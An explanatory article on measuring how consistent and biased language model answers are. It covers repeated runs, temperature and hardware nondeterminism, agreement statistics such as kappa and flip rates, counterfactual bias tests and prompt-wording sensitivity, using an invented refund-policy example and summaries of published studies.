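# Measuring consistency and bias in language model answers across prompt variants and repeated trials

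## Consistency, bias and the sources of variation in a model's answers

A language model is a computer program that takes text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model can answer the same question differently when someone asks it again, when the wording changes, or when an irrelevant detail such as a person's name changes. Researchers who study consistency and bias measure these differences and try to find their causes. They borrow much of their statistics from medicine and psychology, where researchers have long had to check whether two doctors read the same scan the same way, or whether a person would get the same score if they retook a test the next day.

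### One answer is one draw

At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one. For a yes-or-no question, the model might put 0.7 on "yes" and 0.3 on "no". A prompt therefore produces a probability distribution over answers, and each reply is a single draw from it. A researcher who asks once and gets "yes" cannot tell whether the model's probability of "yes" is 0.7 or 0.99. If it is 0.7, two draws agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, not much higher than the 0.5 for two tosses of a fair coin. One participant in the research for *Beyond One Output* (2026) recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times so that she could see the rarer answers.

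A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can read the distribution of answers directly. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a procedure that scores every candidate answer to a survey question and rescales the scores to sum to one. Without that access, the researcher has to repeat the prompt and count the answers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asks a model each question five times and uses each answer's share as the estimate of its probability. Five trials give only a rough estimate, since a model that answers yes with probability 0.7 will give five yeses in a row about one time in six.

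The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales. At $T = 1$ the 0.7 stays as it is, at $T = 0.2$ it becomes 0.986, and at zero the software always takes the likeliest token. A low temperature therefore makes answers look steadier without reducing the model's uncertainty, and Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that a setting of zero hides that uncertainty. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers, as Anthropic notes in the documentation for its Claude models. One cause is the way a provider's servers process requests in batches. Evaluators can't always choose the temperature either. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a user sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude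 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

### Sixty invented answers

Suppose a shop has a written refund policy and wants to know whether a model can apply it. A researcher writes four customer cases, each with a right answer that follows from the policy. Each case is an item, meaning one question, case or task in an evaluation. She puts every item to the model in three wordings, or prompt variants. Variant A asks "Does this customer qualify for a refund?", variant B "Is this customer entitled to a refund?" and variant C "Under the policy, is a refund due to this customer?" She sends each of the twelve resulting prompts five times with identical settings, and each of those executions is a run. (Other documents use other words. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a body of nine countries and the European Union, has "test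 items" and "trials".)

The last step is scoring, which turns each reply into something countable. Real replies can be paragraphs long, and researchers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the first model's answers. Here every reply is a plain yes (Y) or no (N).

| Item | Right answer | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | YYYYY | YYYYY | YYYYY |
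| 2 | Y | YYNYY | YNYNY | NNYNN |
| 3 | N | YYYYY | YYYYY | YYYYY |
| 4 | N | NNNNN | YYNYY | NNNNN |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, here 34 of 60, or 57%. It was 70% under variant A, 45% under B and 55% under C. If the researcher had sent each item only once, in one wording, she would have found 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the wording and chance.

Consistency is the degree to which answers agree, whether or not they are correct. The simplest measure is the share of the most common answer in each cell, so YYYYY counts as 1 and YYNYY as 0.8. *Do LLMs Have Values?* applies it to repeated runs, and *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) applies it to different wordings. The average over the twelve cells is 0.92, which is less impressive than it sounds because the measure has a high minimum. With five answers and only two options, the most common answer must appear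 at least three times, so the measure can't fall below 0.6. A model that chose between the two options at random with equal probability would average about 0.69.

A stricter measure looks at pairs. Five runs make ten pairs; all ten agree in YYYYY, six agree in a four-to-one split and four in a three-to-two split. The average here is 0.85. Some of that agreement would still arise by chance, and the kappa coefficient takes it out:

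$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

What counts as chance is a choice. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, explain three common definitions by imagining that raters toss coins: a fair coin, an unfair coin that all of them share, or an unfair coin for each rater that matches that rater's own habits. Runs of an identical prompt are interchangeable, so the shared coin suits them. In the table 42 of the 60 answers are yes. The shared coin therefore lands on yes with probability 0.7, two tosses agree with probability 0.58, and

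$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = 0.64.$$

Krippendorff's alpha is nearly the same coefficient, with a correction for small samples. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports it for ten identical runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use another formula, the average of $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of successful runs on a task. It gives 0.76 here. The same sixty answers thus have a consistency of 0.92, 0.85, 0.76 or 0.64 depending on the formula, so a consistency figure is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

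The usual measure for comparing different prompts, rather than repeats of one prompt, is the flip rate, the share of items whose answer changes between two versions. With five runs per cell, it makes sense to compare majority answers. Only item 4 changes between variants A and B, and only item 2 changes between A and C, so both flip rates are 25%. Both items change between B and C, so that flip rate is 50%. B and C are still equally accurate by majority answer, with two of four items right, because item 2 goes from right to wrong while item 4 goes from wrong to right.

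If a model gets some questions newly right and the same number newly wrong, its average accuracy doesn't change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions for 13 models and found that accuracy typically moved by five percentage points or less, while up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong.

Kappa can also be used to compare wordings. Each wording may lean towards yes or no to a different degree, so it is better to calculate chance agreement from each wording's own share of yes answers, as Cohen's kappa does. This distinguishes two comparisons that have the same flip rate. Variants A and C agree on three items of four, where chance would give two, so kappa is 0.5. Variants A and B also agree on three of four, but chance would give three, so kappa is 0. B's majority answer is yes for every item, so it would agree with A wherever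 A's answer is yes, even without distinguishing between cases. Whether a kappa of 0 is a fair assessment of B depends on the purpose. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that kappa can be near zero even when raw agreement is as high as 0.85, if the cases are much alike. Reporting both kappa and raw agreement is therefore safer.

### Wrong, unsteady or biased

Item 3 has the best consistency in the table and the worst accuracy. The model grants the refund all fifteen times, although the policy forbids it. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), which deals with medical questions, warns of this same combination. It is probably the combination that most easily misleads users, because asking again seems to confirm the answer.

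Item 2 is the reverse, with eight yes answers out of fifteen. The model is right on average, but a customer who asks once has nearly an even chance of getting the wrong decision. To expose items like this, *BrainBench* (2026) reports the share of questions that a model gets right in all ten runs alongside its ordinary accuracy. In the refund table, only item 1 is right in all fifteen runs, while three of the four items are right at least once. Faghih and colleagues compute the same two figures across wordings and call the difference the reliability gap. Accuracy alone can't reveal this gap, because a model that always fails on the same half of its tasks and a model that fails at random half the time both score 50%. The shop owner could work around the first model's failures by sending those cases to a person.

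Measuring bias requires a different comparison, in which the researcher changes an attribute that should not affect the answer. For example, she might write each of 100 new refund cases twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Two prompts that differ only in one such attribute form a counterfactual pair. Suppose the decision differs within 20 of the 100 pairs, a flip rate of 20%. If only the man gets the refund in ten of those pairs and only the woman gets it in the other ten, men and women receive equally many refunds, and the researcher has found inconsistency. If only the man gets it in 18 pairs and only the woman in 2, the flip rate is still 20%, but women receive 16 fewer refunds than men per hundred cases. This is systematic bias, which means that changing an attribute that should not matter shifts the answers in a consistent direction.

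*Visual assessment of movement quality*, a study of how consistently raters judge a squat test, calls this calculation the bias index. It is defined as $(b - c)/n$, where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of disagreements in each direction and $n$ is the total number of pairs. The even split has an index of 0 and the lopsided one an index of 0.16. The tests on counterfactual pairs, described later, address how lopsided a split must be before chance is no longer a good explanation.

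An index of zero doesn't rule out bias, because opposite biases can cancel. A man's name might help in disputes about electronics and hurt in disputes about clothing. Repeated runs give some help in detecting such biases. If a case yields YYYYY with one name and NNNNN with the other, chance is an unlikely cause, although a harmless rewording might have had the same effect, which good designs also have to rule out. A model that answers this way is perfectly consistent from run to run and may still be biased, so a high consistency score doesn't show that a model is unbiased.

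### What a result should hold over

Any of these figures would change somewhat if the researcher repeated the study. Variance, the basic measure of scatter, is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If each answer scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and a share $p$ of the answers are right, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when half the answers are right.

The standard error is the typical amount by which the average itself would vary if the researcher repeated the whole study many times. For $n$ independent scores it is $\sqrt{\text{variance}/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many scores. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. The 95% means that, across many repeated studies, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value.

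Kappa, like accuracy, should be reported with an interval. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians classify 20 heart-rate traces, and kappa is 0.45 with an interval from 0.22 to 0.67. That range is compatible with anything from rather poor to fairly good agreement.

That formula assumes independent scores, but the sixty refund answers aren't independent, because fifteen of them concern the same customer. Treating them as independent gives an accuracy of 57% with an interval from 44% to 69%. The right calculation depends on what the researcher wants to know. If she cares only about these four cases in these three wordings, only chance differences between runs matter, and the interval narrows to between 50% and 64%. For the same four cases in other wordings of the same sort, she has to use the spread between the variants (70%, 45% and 55%), and the interval widens to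 between 42% and 71%. For refund cases in general, she effectively has four observations, one per item, and the interval runs from 15% to 98%. The last two intervals are still too narrow, because the factor of 1.96 assumes far more than three wordings or four items.

Which of these intervals is correct depends on the question being asked about the data. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* explains, so the choice between them can change a conclusion.

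The choice of wording adds uncertainty to a result, as the choice of items does, and testing more items doesn't reduce the uncertainty from wording. If the researcher had used only variant A on ten thousand cases, her interval around variant A's accuracy would have been very narrow, but it would not have accounted for how the model would have done with variant B. Messing's framework treats items and wordings as random factors, meaning samples from a larger set, and the choice of model as a fixed factor. Under this framework, the error from wording shrinks only as the number of wordings grows.

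For every design, the reader therefore has to ask whether the result should hold only for the items, wording, model and temperature tested, or also for similar items, other reasonable wordings, and other models and temperatures. Statistics alone cannot fully answer this question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the hypothetical example of a coding test with very stable scores whose questions came from a popular tutorial website. If the best-scoring models were the ones trained on that site, then even with stable scores the test would be measuring how well they had memorised it.

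## Repeating the same prompt

The simplest way to measure consistency is to send a model the same prompt many times without changing anything between runs. Any differences among the answers then come from the model or from the computers that run it.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

At temperatures above zero, the software samples each token and adds it to the text from which the model predicts the next one. One different word early in an answer can therefore change everything after it, and long answers almost never repeat word for word. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01 at each of 200 steps. Two runs will pick the same token at any one step 98% of the time but agree at all 200 steps only about 2% of the time.

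Answers can differ even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw, because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs a huge number of such sums for every token, and the tiny errors can change which token is most likely when two are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same prompt put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Software that always takes the most likely token therefore wrote a different word in each run, and the two answers diverged from there.

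Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of the additions between runs to the scheduling of parallel threads on graphics processors (GPUs). The AI company Thinking Machines Lab disputes this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. Their explanation is that servers process requests from several users together in batches, and the software divides up the sums differently depending on the batch size. Users of a busy service can't see or control the batch size, so its effect looks random. The researchers call a calculation batch-invariant if its result doesn't depend on the batch size.

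To test this, the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence for the company's explanation, since only the software changed. The fix slows down text generation. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. It also works only within one type of hardware, because batch-invariant calculations can still give different results on different GPU designs, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

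Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences can affect test scores. They ran four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. This figure is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500 test, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Because the setup varied between runs, a researcher who repeats a prompt on one machine would probably see less variation.

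When Yuan and colleagues stored numbers in 32 bits instead of 16, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME'24 and to 0.12 points on MATH500, but using 32 bits doubles the memory and running time. They advise researchers either to use 32 bits or to run the test several times at a temperature above zero and report the mean with error bars.

### Measuring agreement between runs

The strictest measure of agreement is the share of items on which all runs give exactly the same answer, but it depends heavily on the number of runs. If a model gives its usual answer with probability 0.9, five runs will all give that answer 59% of the time, and ten runs only 35% of the time. The share of runs that give the most common answer is less affected, though it tends to be too high when there are few runs. The expected share of agreeing pairs is the same for any number of runs.

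Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, extend the pairwise measure to answers of any kind. For $R$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_R$ to one prompt, it is

$$U = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{i<j} k(y_i, y_j),$$

where $k$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1. If $k$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, $U$ is the share of agreeing pairs. If $k$ measures similarity of meaning, two paraphrases can count as full agreement. Raj and colleagues also offer a statistical test of whether consistency is perfect, but this seems of limited use, since a single disagreement already proves that it isn't.

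For free text, the choice of $k$ can matter more than anything else. Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times how long a customer has to return a purchase. Five answers are "14 days", three are "two weeks" and two are "30 days". Exact matching finds agreement in 14 of the 45 pairs, or 31%. Grouping the answers by meaning first gives one group of eight and one of two, and 64% of pairs agree.

Entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups, can be applied to the same counts:

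$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$. The entropy is 0 when all answers fall into one group and 1 when they split evenly between two. In the example it is 1.49 for the three exact wordings and 0.72 for the two groups of meaning. Researchers often form the groups by using a second, smaller language model to judge whether one answer entails another. "Queens, New York" entails "New York City", since Queens is part of the city, but the reverse doesn't hold. The 8 unusual texts about Feynman therefore count as disagreeing with the other 992 only if the rule requires entailment in both directions.

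A measure of meaning should presumably match readers' judgments. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) checked this with 2,976 people in the United States. They took 50 questions about short stories and 50 messages that people had sent to chatbots, and collected ten answers to each from one of three small models. Each participant rated the similarity of five pairs of answers on a six-point scale. The researchers averaged the ratings to get a human consistency score and compared it with automatic scores.

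The best existing measure converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning did worse. For single pairs of answers, the correlations depended strongly on the kind of prompt. They ranged from 0.53 to 0.91 on the story questions, depending on the model and the measure, but only from 0.51 to 0.70 on the real messages.

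Wu and colleagues conclude that automatic measures typically don't align well with human perception. That seems fair for the real messages but rather harsh for the story questions, where two of the three models had correlations above 0.8. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard, since agreement among the raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 even after the researchers removed the highest and lowest rating of each pair. A study that scores open-ended answers automatically should still check a sample against human ratings, particularly if its prompts resemble ordinary chatbot use.

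Agents need different measures. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a database, and what usually matters is whether the task succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ tries, known as pass@k, is $1 - (1-p)^k$. The probability of success in all $k$ tries, known as pass^k, is $p^k$. For a success rate of 0.8 and five tries,

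$$1 - 0.2^5 = 0.9997 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8^5 = 0.328.$$

The same agent will almost certainly succeed at least once, but it will succeed every time in only about a third of cases. The chance of at least one success matters if someone can check the results and keep a good one, as a programmer can by running tests on code. The chance of succeeding every time matters if every try affects a customer.

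The two formulas apply to a single task. For a whole benchmark (a standard set of test items), the figures also depend on how the failures are spread over the tasks. If the average success rate is 0.8, both figures are 80% when the agent always fails on the same tasks and always succeeds on the rest, but they are 99.97% and 32.8% when it has a 0.8 chance of succeeding on each task.

### What repeated runs have found

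Free-text answers vary the most. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent everyday requests, such as advice on starting a vegetable garden, 20 or 30 times each to two small models, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and a locally run Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature zero, the number of distinct texts was 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for Llama, which would be about seven and three texts in 30 runs. At temperature 0.7 it was 99% for both, so almost every run produced a new text. Llama ran on a single GPU with a batch size of one, so changes in batch size shouldn't explain its variation, and the cause is unclear. These counts treat any change of wording as a difference, so they don't measure how often the advice itself changed.

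Multiple-choice questions avoid that difficulty because each answer is a single letter. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when asked the same questions ten times, small models, with 2 to 10 billion parameters, typically answer between 50% and 85% of them consistently. An earlier version, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025), defines an answer as consistent if at least nine of the ten runs give the same letter. The researchers chose this threshold to represent a model that gives its answer 99% of the time, but a model that gives its usual answer to each question only 90% of the time would still meet it on 74% of questions.

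The following figures from the earlier version are for MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge with four options per question.

| Model | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Of these, answered correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 73% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 86% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 74% | 55% | 48.5% |
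| DeepSeek 7B | 1.0 | 34% | 71% | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 94% | 83% | 80.5% |

The higher temperature cut the share of consistent answers from the smaller Llama by more than a third, while its accuracy fell by only three points. Accuracy also varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points or less across the ten runs in every row of the table. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right roughly cancel, as they do when researchers reword questions, so a stable total score is poor evidence that a model's individual answers are stable.

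The 70-billion-parameter model was far more consistent, as were the study's two other models of similar size. Greater ability is one likely reason. Pinhanez and colleagues suggest that larger models may also have memorised more of the test from their training data. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to the best current models.

Agreement across runs was weak evidence of correctness. At the lower temperature, DeepSeek 7B gave the same wrong answer at least nine times in ten on 33% of all questions. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, BioMistral 7B did so on 49%, despite its training on medical text. Keeping only the consistent answers raised accuracy on MMLU-Redux, as the table shows, but slightly lowered BioMistral's accuracy on MedQA, from 37% to 34%. Anyone using agreement as a filter would first have to check it against known answers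 for the same model and subject.

Agents have more opportunities to vary, because each step affects the next. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University gave agents 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the work as covering 14 models, over 500 benchmark runs and twelve metrics, and the published version has 15 models. Four of the metrics measure consistency: whether the agent reaches the same outcome, takes the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money.

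Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every run. The kinds of action the agents took varied less between runs than the order in which they took them. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than an overall reliability score that combines consistency with robustness and the accuracy of the agents' own confidence ratings. The comment to NIST concludes that a single run shouldn't count as evidence of reliable capability.

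In contrast to the multiple-choice results, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The measure may be another reason, since an agent that fails a task all five times gets the maximum consistency score. The measure also somewhat overstates the consistency of erratic agents. With five runs, a task on which an agent succeeds at random half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of the intended 0.

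The system that appears better can also change from one run to the next. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran every configuration 30 times on six kinds of task, including number puzzles, programming and sonnet writing. They compared 12 models and ten strategies for using a single model, such as having it reason step by step or search through many partial solutions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the best strategy outscored its closest rival in 77% of paired runs, and the best model outscored its closest rival in 88%. In nearly a quarter of cases, a researcher who ran each of the two strategies once would therefore not find the better one ahead.

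Potatmitis and colleagues then tried to make the scores steadier. Lowering the temperature to zero didn't reduce the spread. This doesn't contradict the results of Nicholson and Pinhanez, because they looked at individual answers, while *ReasonBENCH* looks at the total score of a run, in which many individual changes cancel out. Several of the strategies also have their own sources of randomness. Clearer prompts raised the average score without reducing the spread, and more reasoning effort mainly raised the cost. But on a number puzzle, scores became both higher and steadier when the researchers replaced the model's own assessment of partial solutions, which some strategies rely on, with a correct one. Errors in the model's assessments had evidently been adding to the variation.

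### How much repetition can help

Repetition costs money, and its benefit for a benchmark score has a limit that is easy to derive. Suppose the model answers item $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$. These probabilities differ because some items are harder than others, and their variance is the between-item variance $\sigma_b^2$. A single run on item $i$ also has a variance of its own, $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the average of this over all items is the within-item variance $\sigma_w^2$. Averaging $R$ runs divides the within-item part by $R$ but leaves the difficulty of the items as it was. Averaging over $n$ items divides both parts by $n$. The variance of the benchmark score is therefore

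$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/R}{n}.$$

Take a test with 164 items, a between-item variance of 0.12 and a within-item variance of 0.04. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

| Runs per item | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\sqrt{(0.12 + 0.04)/164}$ | 3.1 points |
| 5 | $\sqrt{(0.12 + 0.008)/164}$ | 2.8 points |
| Unlimited | $\sqrt{0.12/164}$ | 2.7 points |

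Running the same 164 items five times instead of once reduces the standard error by only about a tenth, and no number of repeats can bring it below 2.7 points. Adding new items reduces it more for the same total number of runs. Running the 164 items twice gives 2.9 points, while running 328 items once gives 2.2.

These figures are for similar items in general. For the 164 items alone, the variance between items no longer counts, and five runs reduce the standard error from 1.6 points to 0.7. Repetition also helps more when two models answer the same items, because item difficulty then partly cancels out of the comparison.

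Whether 0.12 and 0.04 are realistic is an empirical matter. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two variances for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They used two prompts and five runs with each, at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it, and the website's own tests decided whether each program was correct. The researchers define a variance ceiling, the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance of the score:

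$$\frac{\text{variance with one run}}{\text{variance with unlimited runs}} = 1 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}$$

In the example with 164 items, the ceiling is 1.33. Across the 14 models with comparable settings, Zhou and colleagues found a median ceiling of 1.34 and a range from 1.05 to 1.71. The width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by at most $1 - 1/\sqrt{1.34}$, or 14%, for the median model and 23% for the model with the highest ceiling. The benefit is small because the models passed either all five trials or none on about 80% of the problems, which leaves little variation for repetition to average out.

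These numbers shouldn't be applied to other tests without checking. The ceiling rises with temperature and is higher for tests with many items that a model gets right about half the time. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per item, enough to estimate both variances roughly. A single run can't separate them, because a wrong answer may come from a hard item or from bad luck.

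Five runs or more can still make sense if new items are expensive. Writing and checking an item costs some amount $c_p$ and one run costs $c_g$, so the whole test costs $n(c_p + R c_g)$. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} \cdot \frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

With variances of 0.12 and 0.04, five runs per item is the best choice if a new item costs 75 times as much as a run. That ratio is plausible for problems that experts must write and verify, but much less plausible for questions that a program can generate.

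Repeating a prompt doesn't reduce errors that all the runs share, such as those caused by the prompt's wording. When Nicholson replaced words in the prompt with synonyms or made other small changes at temperature zero, the share of distinct texts rose from 24% to 57% for gpt-4o-mini and from 9% to 27% for Llama. A model that gives one customer the same answer in every run may still give a different answer to another customer who words the same request differently.

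## Rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning

People who ask the same question in different words, or with spelling mistakes and stray spaces, should get the same answer. Prompt sensitivity is how much answers or scores change when the prompt's wording or format changes but its meaning stays the same.

### Building a set of variants

The researcher first decides what to change in the prompt. She could vary the wording of the instruction, the punctuation between parts of the prompt, or the order of the answer options. She could also introduce typing errors, add meaningless characters, or add context such as "You are an expert in medicine". Typing errors and everyday rewording matter most for a shop that answers customers in a chat window. A team comparing models on a public benchmark has more reason to test format, since other teams may lay out the same questions differently.

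Next she generates the variants, either by rule or with a language model. Rules give more control. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar in which each part of a prompt has a label, a separator and a slot for text. The grammar can turn "Passage:" into "PASSAGE:" or move the answer to a new line, but it never replaces a word, which nearly guarantees that the meaning stays the same.

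A language model can produce more varied wordings, but it makes mistakes. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo either to rephrase an instruction directly or to describe the task and then write new instructions, in one request or over three. They read every paraphrase and rejected 10% as wrong for one group of tasks and 16% for another.

Checking that a reworded prompt keeps its meaning can be surprisingly hard. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives examples of how easily rewording can change a text's meaning. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning. "We met at the club" means the same as "We met at the nightclub" only if the speaker doesn't mean a sports club.

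For an evaluation, a weaker standard is usually enough. The right answer must stay the same, and the prompt must still contain everything needed to find it. In the refund example, "Is a refund due to this customer?" meets this standard, but "Would you give this customer a refund?" doesn't, because the answer depends on the model's generosity rather than the policy. Even reordering the options can change the right answer if one of them is "both A and B".

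Finally, the researcher crosses the variants with the items by sending every item in every variant. If one variant got the easy items and another the hard ones, she couldn't tell the effect of wording from the effect of difficulty. Crossing also shows whether a wording worsens the answers to all items or only some.

Testing a thousand items in ten variants with five runs each takes 50,000 prompts, so costs rise quickly. To save money, Mizrahi and colleagues tested each paraphrase on 100 randomly chosen items per task. Sclar and colleagues used a search algorithm that runs most of its tests on the formats that look best or worst so far. With GPT-3.5, it covered 320 formats on 53 tasks for an average of less than ten dollars per task.

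### Early findings on format, wording and option order

Sclar and colleagues found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent prompt formats. But with ten random formats per task, the median difference between the best and the worst was 7.5 points. The effect persisted in larger models, in models with instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions), and when the prompt included worked examples.

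A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the trailing model led by at least two points in a different format.

Mizrahi and colleagues tested the effect of wording on 20 models and 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million combinations of model, paraphrase and item. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% and raised that of a larger Flan-T5 model by 46%. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first out of eleven with one paraphrase and ninth with another, in the most extreme pair.

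The order of the answer options also matters. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found that minor changes, such as reordering the options or using another method to select the model's answer, shifted models by up to eight places on a leaderboard.

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested whether models favor answers in particular positions. It rearranged a whole test so that the right answer was always A, then always B, and so on. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, accuracy varied by 4 to 13.5 points, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 405B led Llama 3.1 70B by one point in one arrangement (70.5% to 69.5%) and by twelve in another (75% to 63%). This design deliberately exaggerates the problem, because an ordinary test spreads the right answers over all positions and much of a model's preference for one letter cancels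 out in the average.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Measures of prompt sensitivity

In the refund example, accuracy was 70%, 45% and 55% under the three wordings. The simplest measure of sensitivity to wording is the spread, the best score minus the worst, which is 25 points here. The spread depends only on the two most extreme scores, so it tends to grow as the researcher adds variants. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected spread is 2.3 standard deviations with five variants, 3.1 with ten and 4.1 with thirty. The same model will therefore tend to look more sensitive in a study with thirty variants than in one with five.

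Chance differences between runs add to the spread too. With 100 items and the within-item variance of 0.04 from the earlier example, a single prompt's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.04/100}$, or 2 points, so ten runs of the same prompt would show a spread of about 6 points. A researcher who tests ten wordings should therefore also run one wording ten times. Sclar and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by reading the model's probabilities for the possible answers directly.

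The standard deviation over variants, 12.6 points in the refund example, doesn't grow systematically with the number of variants. But it can be high because of either general scatter or a single disastrous prompt. Nalbandyan and colleagues used ten prompts, one of which told the model to reply with only a single letter. That prompt sharply lowered every model's accuracy on two benchmarks, and they left it out of their further analysis. Accuracy probably fell because the prompt kept the models from reasoning before they answered, while some of the other prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. If so, the ten prompts weren't really equivalent.

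A third option is to report the score under the worst prompt. This suits a company that can't control how its customers write, but it doesn't show how common such bad wordings are. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), cites a case from earlier research in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored as low as 9.4% with its worst prompt, and the gap between best and worst reached 45 points.

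"Worst" can also mean either the worst single wording across all items or the worst wording for each item. When scored by majority answer, the worst single wording in the refund table gets two of the four items right, or 50%. If each item gets its own worst wording, only item 1 is right, and the score falls to 25%.

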